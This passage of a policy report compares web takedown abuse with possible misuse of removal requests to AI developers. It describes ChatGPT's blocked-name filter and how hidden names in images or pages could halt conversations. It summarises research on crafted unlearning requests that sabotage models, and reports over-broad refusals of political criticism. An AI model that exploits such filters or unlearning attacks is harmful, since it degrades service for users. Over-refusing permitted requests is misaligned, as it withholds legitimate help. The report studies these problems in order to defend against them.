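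These cases show that organised abuse exists and can succeed for years, but not how common it is, since undiscovered schemes are missing from the record. Tewari could find the backdated notices because Google had sent copies to Lumen. Most companies publish nothing comparable, so similar schemes against their services would be much harder to detect.

### How often Google refuses to forget

Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the "right to be forgotten", people can ask a search engine to stop showing certain pages in searches for their name. The search engine has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information.

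Google has refused roughly half of the web addresses in these requests. In 2019, its researchers reported that 1,000 requesters, including law firms and reputation companies, accounted for 16 per cent of the requests over five years.

Google may refuse a request made in good faith, such as one from someone who sincerely believes that the public no longer needs to know about their old conviction. This refusal rate also isn't directly comparable to the 3 per cent for copyright, since most copyright reports concern obvious pirate sites. But the figures suggest that when a company judges each request on its merits, many requests fail. A system that granted every request would have hidden millions of pages that Google thought the public should be able to find.

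### Why removing is the safe choice

Section 512 rewards a website for removing material and rarely punishes anyone for asking. Suppose a website is 95 per cent sure that a notice is wrong. A US court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. At that maximum, the expected cost of ignoring the notice is

5% × $150,000 = $7,500

before any legal fees. Removing one user's video costs almost nothing, and the law generally protects a website that removes material in good faith. One platform told Urban and colleagues that it was "betting the company" each time it decided that a notice was illegitimate. Four of the services they interviewed complied with every request.

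The sender risks much less. A notice must include a sworn statement that the sender has authority to act for the copyright owner, but not that the material infringes. Section 512(f) makes anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes liable, but the victim can recover only proven losses and legal costs, which for a home video may be close to nothing.

*Lenz v. Universal* made such claims even harder to win. In 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy", and Universal had YouTube remove it. Lenz sued under section 512(f). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But it also held that the owner needs only an honest belief that the use is unlawful, even an unreasonable one. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018.

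Victims of takedown abuse occasionally win in court. In 2004, a court found that Diebold, a voting machine maker, had violated section 512(f) by using copyright notices against people who published its embarrassing internal emails. The company had evidently known that some of the emails were fair to publish. A sender who never thinks carefully about the law is much harder to hold liable.

Counter-notices were supposed to protect users, but few people send them. Among the platforms and rights holders that Urban and colleagues interviewed, only one reported receiving more than a handful a year. To send one, a user has to give their name and address to whoever sent the takedown notice and accept the risk of being sued. One platform described allegedly abusive former husbands sending notices about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived. Search engines don't have to tell a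 website's owner about a notice.

Restoring material also takes too long for anything urgent. In October 2008, shortly before the presidential election, YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign videos after copyright complaints, and restoring them meant waiting ten business days or more.

Rights holders have their own complaints about counter-notices. One told Urban and colleagues that it had sent nearly 9,000 notices to Google in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two were due to its own mistakes, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that knew it wouldn't sue them in those countries. Many YouTube users seem to misunderstand the procedure. In late 2023, YouTube rejected about three quarters of counter-notices, including some from people who thought crediting the owner was as good as having permission.

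Urban and colleagues recommend making senders swear that their claims are accurate, raising the penalties for false notices, letting platforms restore material without the ten-day wait, and reducing the damages that platforms fear. These changes would help most against careless or dishonest senders whom a court can reach, but would do little about someone abroad who sends notices under a fake name.

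### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also gives victims a faster removal procedure than copyright owners have. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

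The request must identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent to its publication. The person who posted the image has no right to send a counter-notice. The Act sets no specific penalty for a false request and protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation when a platform fails to remove an image, but not when it removes too much.

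There are strong reasons to remove intimate images quickly. They spread fast, and a counter-notice could put the victim in contact with the person who posted them. Removing a lawful image by mistake also usually does less harm than leaving an unlawful one up. But the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims and supports the criminal ban, warned that the removal procedure could be misused because it lacked safeguards against false reports.

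The danger is greatest for pictures that aren't intimate, such as an unflattering news photograph. A human reviewer can immediately reject a request to remove it, but a platform with thousands of requests and a 48-hour limit may let software decide. Consent is harder to judge, because the image doesn't show whether the person agreed to its publication.

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host content from users or regularly publish intimate images without consent. If someone posts a fake nude made with Grok on X, X has to remove the post and the identical copies. The Act does not require xAI to change Grok so that it can't make the picture again. An image generator that shows each result only to the person who requested it may not be a covered platform.

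Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself, and xAI sued to block that law in July 2026. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, condemns such tools but considers the law far too broad and very probably unconstitutional. Banning the tools could prevent images from being made, so that no one has to report them, but a badly drafted ban could also cover software with lawful uses.

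The FTC began its enforcement in May 2026 by sending warning letters to a dozen websites, urging them to comply. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a website where they can report a platform that has missed the deadline. These reports will help the FTC find platforms that do too little. People whose lawful posts were taken down have no equivalent place to complain, so the FTC will collect little evidence of misuse.

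### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would create a similar procedure for voices and faces. It would give people a federal right over realistic digital replicas of themselves, with exceptions for uses such as news, criticism and parody. Senators and representatives reintroduced it in April 2025. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

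The bill would require a platform that receives a valid notice to remove the replica and use a digital fingerprint to keep out further copies. It would also create liability for products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of a particular person. That liability would therefore apply directly to some AI tools, but not to a general image model merely because someone misused it.

The bill penalises false notices more severely than section 512(f) does. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that a replica is unauthorised would owe $25,000 per notice, or actual damages if they are higher. A comedian who lost a parody video would no longer have to prove a large financial loss, but would still have to find the sender and then show that the sender knew the claim was false. Most claims under section 512(f) fail because the sender's knowledge can't be proved.

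Getting the video back would also be harder than with a section 512 counter-notice. The platform could restore it without risking liability only if the comedian filed a lawsuit within 14 days.

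## How removal requests against models could be misused

Someone who wants a newspaper article to disappear can send Google a false copyright notice, and may also want chatbots to stop mentioning what the article reported. There seems to be no public report yet of a fraudulent removal request to an AI company, but outsiders rarely see these requests, and a successful fraud would leave little trace. For now, the best way to predict how removal requests to AI companies could be misused is to ask what caused each kind of abuse on the web and whether the same cause applies to models.

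### What the web record predicts

Automated systems that sent takedown notices for web pages often matched only a name or title, so a notice for the singer Usher targeted *House of Usher*. A reviewer could open the address in the notice and see the mistake. A request about a model has no address, so the company may have only a name to check. Mistaken identity should therefore be common in requests about people and rarer in requests about lyrics, where the company can compare the wording.

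People also used copyright notices against things that copyright doesn't protect, since a notice is free and the sender needs no legal advice. Removal requests against models could be misused for the same reason. Artists may also be tempted to send them over imitations of their style, because a chatbot can write a new song in a songwriter's style and many artists object to that. Weak claims are also harder to reject when they concern a model. A website can compare the two files, but a developer first has to get the model to produce something and then judge whether it is too similar.

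People can still silence critics on the web by falsely claiming to own an article, because the search engine can't easily check who owns it. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly removed a report about a search-optimisation firm. Montti's *Google's DMCA Crisis Is Disrupting The Web. It Will Only Get Worse* (2026) reports that bad actors are getting legitimate pages removed from Google.

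The motive carries over to chatbots, which give one summary where a search engine gives a page of links. *How to fix what ChatGPT and Gemini say about you* (Jones, 2026), a promotional article for a reputation firm, uses this point to attract clients. But Jones advises changing the web pages that chatbots draw on, rather than writing to the developers. The article is therefore evidence of a market for better answers, but not of false demands to developers. Jones's advice also suggests that false notices to search engines may already affect chatbots, because a chatbot that searches the web can't use articles missing from its search results.

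Bulk takedown requests arose because software made each extra notice almost free to send. Urban and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which automated sending pushed the busiest platforms to automate their processing, which made bulk sending more practical. Most of the services they studied still received few notices and had people review them. AI companies could end up in either position. Software could prompt a chatbot for a million songs and file a complaint about every near match, but a company could handle that many complaints only with a blocklist, because unlearning a million songs would ruin the model.

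Websites removed too much because removal cost them nothing and refusal risked large damages. A developer has no safe harbour to protect when the content comes from its own model, but it still has a reason to comply when the remedy is easy, because adding a name to a filter takes minutes and a lawsuit can take years. When the remedy is expensive, the developer has more reason to refuse. OpenAI fought GEMA in court over nine lyrics and told Max Schrems that it couldn't correct his date of birth. Developers will probably grant too many requests for filters and resist most requests to change a model's parameters, whether or not the claims are valid.

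### Where the comparison with websites weakens

When a company removes a song's chorus from a chatbot, there is no uploader who could object. If the removal also deletes two critics' comments on the song and a fan's translation, the critics and the translator have no account with the company and no reason to suspect anything. Nobody therefore hears about the mistake, which is a larger loss than the formal right to send a counter-notice, since few uploaders use that right anyway.

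Users often don't notice when a model has unlearned something, because it usually still gives a fluent answer, whereas a removed web page often leaves a dead link. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that even a visible refusal is hard to explain. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent of requests about permissive ones, even though the Board sent every request from Australia.

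The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training data, later safety training or deliberate restrictions. The models' own explanations were unreliable. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Nothing in the study suggests that removal requests were responsible. But a user who gets one refusal is unlikely to find out the reason for it when a systematic test of ten models couldn't explain a pattern of refusals.

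A change to a model also affects everyone who uses it, including customers of other companies that build products on it. A mistaken change is hard to undo, even if the company kept the old parameters. Suppose it has unlearned 50 other songs since then. Restoring the saved version would bring back all 50, so the company would have to redo every change it made after the mistaken one.

A narrow removal request may do little harm even if the sender has no right to make it. If a chatbot wrongly refuses to recite one chorus, the user can find the words elsewhere and the chatbot can still discuss the song. An unjustified request to remove a lyric therefore matters much less than one to remove mention of a politician's bribery conviction, which voters may ask about.

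### The names ChatGPT refused to produce

The closest thing to a test of these predictions came in late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT displayed an error message and ended the conversation whenever an answer included the name David Mayer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the chatbot's output. By trial and error, users found five more blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The block did not affect developers who used OpenAI's models through its API.

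Hood's case shows how a narrow complaint can lead to a broad block. ChatGPT had produced false statements that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT was ending its responses when it reached Hood's name, so users couldn't learn from it that he was the whistleblower. Ars Technica suggested that his complaint may have been the origin of the name filter.

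ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Turley wrote publicly about the allegation but told 404 Media that he hadn't sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, Scorza had asked for deletion under the GDPR, while Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had made no request and didn't know why he was on the list. Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI, was not on the list.

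OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it lifted ChatGPT's block on the name about a week after users first discussed it. It didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about the other blocked names. Some users guessed, without evidence, that the block was meant for David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. Hundreds or thousands of other people probably share the name. During the block, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

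The filter also gave outsiders a way to interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that an image with the name in barely visible letters could end a conversation without the user knowing why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website's owner might add a blocked name to a page to stop ChatGPT from reading it.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, reported in April that ChatGPT still wouldn't answer questions about Turley. The group suspected political bias, but that fits poorly with a list of blocked names that includes an Australian mayor and an Italian data protection specialist. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, suggested that blocking a name was the default response to an embarrassing and potentially expensive error, and complained that it left people with "little recourse or response".

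The episode supports the prediction that developers overuse easy remedies, and the block on Mayer shows how flagging one name can affect many people. It is not evidence of fraud, since Hood and Turley had real grievances, and the blocks seem to have hurt the people they were supposed to protect. Techdirt argues that blocking names is an easy way to quiet people who make loud threats, but can't be sustained as more people make them. Users found only six blocked names, though, and ChatGPT must have made false statements about far more people, so OpenAI was evidently not blocking everyone ChatGPT had misdescribed.

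### Requests that damage the model

Unlearning changes parameters that the model also uses for other material, whereas taking down a web page leaves every other page intact. An attacker could therefore request the removal of one thing in order to damage the model's performance on another.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested this on models that sort images into categories. They submitted 10 to 100 images that were designed to do damage but looked almost the same as real training images, then applied gradient ascent or one of two variants. In the worst cases, accuracy on new images fell to 3.6 per cent on one standard dataset and 0.4 per cent on another, a loss of more than 80 percentage points on each. The attack could also badly damage accuracy on one category while the rest lost less than 10 points. Variants of gradient ascent that try to protect the retain set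 did not prevent the damage.

They then tried six ways to check whether a submitted image was really in the training data. Four compared short fingerprints of the images, one compared embeddings, and one compared the pixels directly. A usable check has to accept an honest person's photograph even if it has been re-saved at lower quality. Most of the checks worked reasonably well against crude attacks but usually failed when the attacker kept the changes small. The attacker's images were then often closer to the originals than the re-saved copies from honest people were.

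A more effective approach was for the company to use the submitted image only to search its own training data, and then unlearn the copy it found there, so that the attacker's version never reached the model. This works only if the company has kept its training data, and an attacker can still do damage by choosing which genuine images to have removed. Removing ten carefully chosen images left the model with an error of 30.9 per cent on the remaining data, compared with 3.8 per cent for an ordinary selection. Huang and colleagues didn't test language models, and they considered the immediate risk low because few companies had deployed unlearning.

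Later research has moved to text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that requests to remove one set of entities can damage a model's knowledge of others not named in the requests. This can happen when the model represents the two in overlapping ways, even if they have no obvious connection. The tests used versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On average, scores for the unnamed targets fell by 0.33, while scores for unrelated material fell by 0.08. Random requests of the same size lowered the targets' scores by 0.05.

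In the worst case, which concerned demographic groups, Llama's score fell from 0.85 to 0.28. The company's usual test would not have detected the damage, because it checks only whether the model has lost what it was asked to remove. Li and colleagues add that honest people could cause the same damage by accident.

They propose that the company compare the model's internal representations before unlearning to find which protected subjects are at risk, then repair those subjects afterwards. The repair raised the worst score from 0.28 to 0.78, but it also restored some of what the company had agreed to remove. For general facts in Llama, one unlearning method had lowered the score for the requested entities from 0.83 to 0.29, and the repair raised it to 0.59, undoing more than half of the removal. The company also has to list the protected subjects in advance, and would probably include major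 diseases and ethnic groups but not a local newspaper or Mira Halden's school.

Questioning the model afterwards is a weaker check. With one question per subject, it missed 25 to 35 per cent of the subjects that the internal comparison had marked as vulnerable, and with three questions it missed 5 to 18 per cent. Some of the missed subjects may have been undamaged, since the internal comparison only estimates risk.

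*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the research to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using requests meant to corrupt both the reasoning and the answer. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reviews several other attacks and concludes that companies will struggle to vet text supplied by strangers. It suggests that requesters give only a name or a similar identifier, and that the company work out what to unlearn. That would keep harmful files out, but relying on a name alone also blocked answers about other people named David Mayer. The company would need another detail, such as an employer or a year of birth, to tell people apart.

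### Which safeguards would help

Requiring proof of ownership would stop the crudest frauds. A songwriter can show a copyright registration or a record with a collecting society such as GEMA, but the author of a private letter usually has neither. Proof can also be faked, for example by backdating a blog post. When a request concerns a false statement, ownership is irrelevant, and the company needs to know who the complainant is and why the statement is wrong.

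Requiring a precise description does more to prevent misuse. The sender should supply the protected text, at least one prompt that produces it, and a record of the model's answer. These identify the material, as a web address does in an ordinary notice. They also expose many claims over style, because the sender will have no matching passage to show. If the company then unlearns the text, it should use its own copies wherever it has them, as in the approach that helped in the image tests.

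Human review is practical for small numbers of requests. At ten minutes per song, one person would need about 3,300 hours, or two years, to check the 20,000 songs in the publishers' second suit against Anthropic. That is little work for a large AI company, but nobody could review billions of requests this way. Urban and colleagues recommend that automated systems flag questionable notices for people to examine, with spot checks on the rest. A developer could use software to approve exact matches for a filter and have a person review every change to the parameters.

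A public log matters more for models than for websites because a model's omissions are hard to see. Urban and colleagues want senders to file every notice in a central archive, and Lumen has shown that such an archive can expose fraud. A log of blocked people needs more care, since publishing the name beside the accusation would repeat the harm. The public version could list the type of claim, the remedy and the date, with the rest available to accredited researchers. The Oversight Board also wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a legal restriction or company policy has affected an answer. Such a notice to users would have explained the broken conversations about David Mayer.

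Notice to affected authors is the hardest safeguard to copy from the web. A company can write to a person before blocking their name, although Turley says OpenAI never did this with him. It can also contact a translator whose work is in the forget set, but it can't write to everyone who shares a blocked name, such as David Mayer. For these people, the best substitute is probably a public notice some weeks before any change to the parameters, although few would read it.

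Penalties deter only senders who can be identified and sued. A letter to a developer about its own model is also probably not a notice under section 512, so that section's penalty for false notices may not apply. Legislators who create a removal procedure for models would have to include a penalty, and could set a minimum amount, as the NO FAKES bill does.

Expiry dates suit filters especially well, as Turley's case shows. ChatGPT produced the false allegation in 2023, and responses about him were still blocked in April 2025. By then OpenAI had newer models and had added web search. If the block had expired after a year, OpenAI would have had to test whether the false claim still appeared. The company should run this test itself so that victims don't have to submit the same complaint every year. Blocks on intimate images, however, shouldn't expire.

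These safeguards should become stricter as the remedy becomes harder to undo.

| Remedy | What the company should require or check | How it can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The exact text or false statement, and a prompt that produces it | Delete the entry, or let it expire |
| Refusal training | The same, plus human review and tests on similar requests | Restore saved parameters, or train the model to answer again |
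| Unlearning | Proof of ownership, the company's own copies of the text, public notice, and tests on material nobody named | Restore a saved version and repeat every later change |
| Model editing | The complainant's identity, evidence of the error, and a check for namesakes | Apply the list of corrections again without the mistaken one |
| Concept erasure | Rights in the character, or the identity of the person shown, plus tests on similar subjects | Restore saved parameters and repeat the other erasures |
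| Retraining or withdrawal | A court ruling, or proof that the company accepts | Return the old model to service, if the company still has it |

### Should doubtful requests get only reversible measures?

The evidence favours using a filter first when a claim is plausible but unproven. It takes effect quickly, and the company can delete it without touching the model. A simple calculation shows why it also makes sense to wait before doing anything permanent. Let *p* be the probability that the request is valid, *H* the harm from leaving a valid request's material in the model, and *M* the harm from removing lawful material by mistake. Changing the parameters is worthwhile only if

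*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *M*

If *H* and *M* are equal, the company should act once it is more than 50 per cent sure. But if a filter already prevents 90 per cent of the harm that leaving the material in would cause, *H* falls to a tenth of *M*, and the company should be at least 91 per cent sure before it changes the parameters.

A reversible measure can still do lasting harm if nobody reverses it. The filter should therefore cover the disputed passage or accusation, not a whole name, and should expire unless the company confirms the claim. Requests to suppress a style or a well-documented conviction should get no measure at all, because even a temporary filter would reward the abuse.

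Rights holders have a strong objection to delay, because the developer decides which requests are doubtful and saves money by postponing an expensive remedy. An independent songwriter with no lawyer will find it harder to prove ownership than a large publisher, so the people with the fewest resources may wait longest. Filters also fail to block some outputs. For someone who objects to the model holding the work at all, a filter doesn't reduce *H*, so the calculation above gives no reason to wait. The Munich court refused to give OpenAI even six months to comply.

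A deadline would address part of this objection. The company could have 30 days after switching on the filter to investigate. If it found no specific reason to doubt the claim by then, it would have to treat the claim as valid and schedule the permanent remedy. A songwriter who has supplied the lyric, proof of ownership and a recording of the chatbot reciting it shouldn't have to wait the full 30 days.

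Delaying action on a removal request is most dangerous just before an open-weight release, because the parameters will be released without a filter and the developer can't recall them. If the developer has received a credible claim, it should resolve it before publishing the model, even if that postpones the release. Requests involving intimate images also justify immediate action on weaker proof, as they do on websites.
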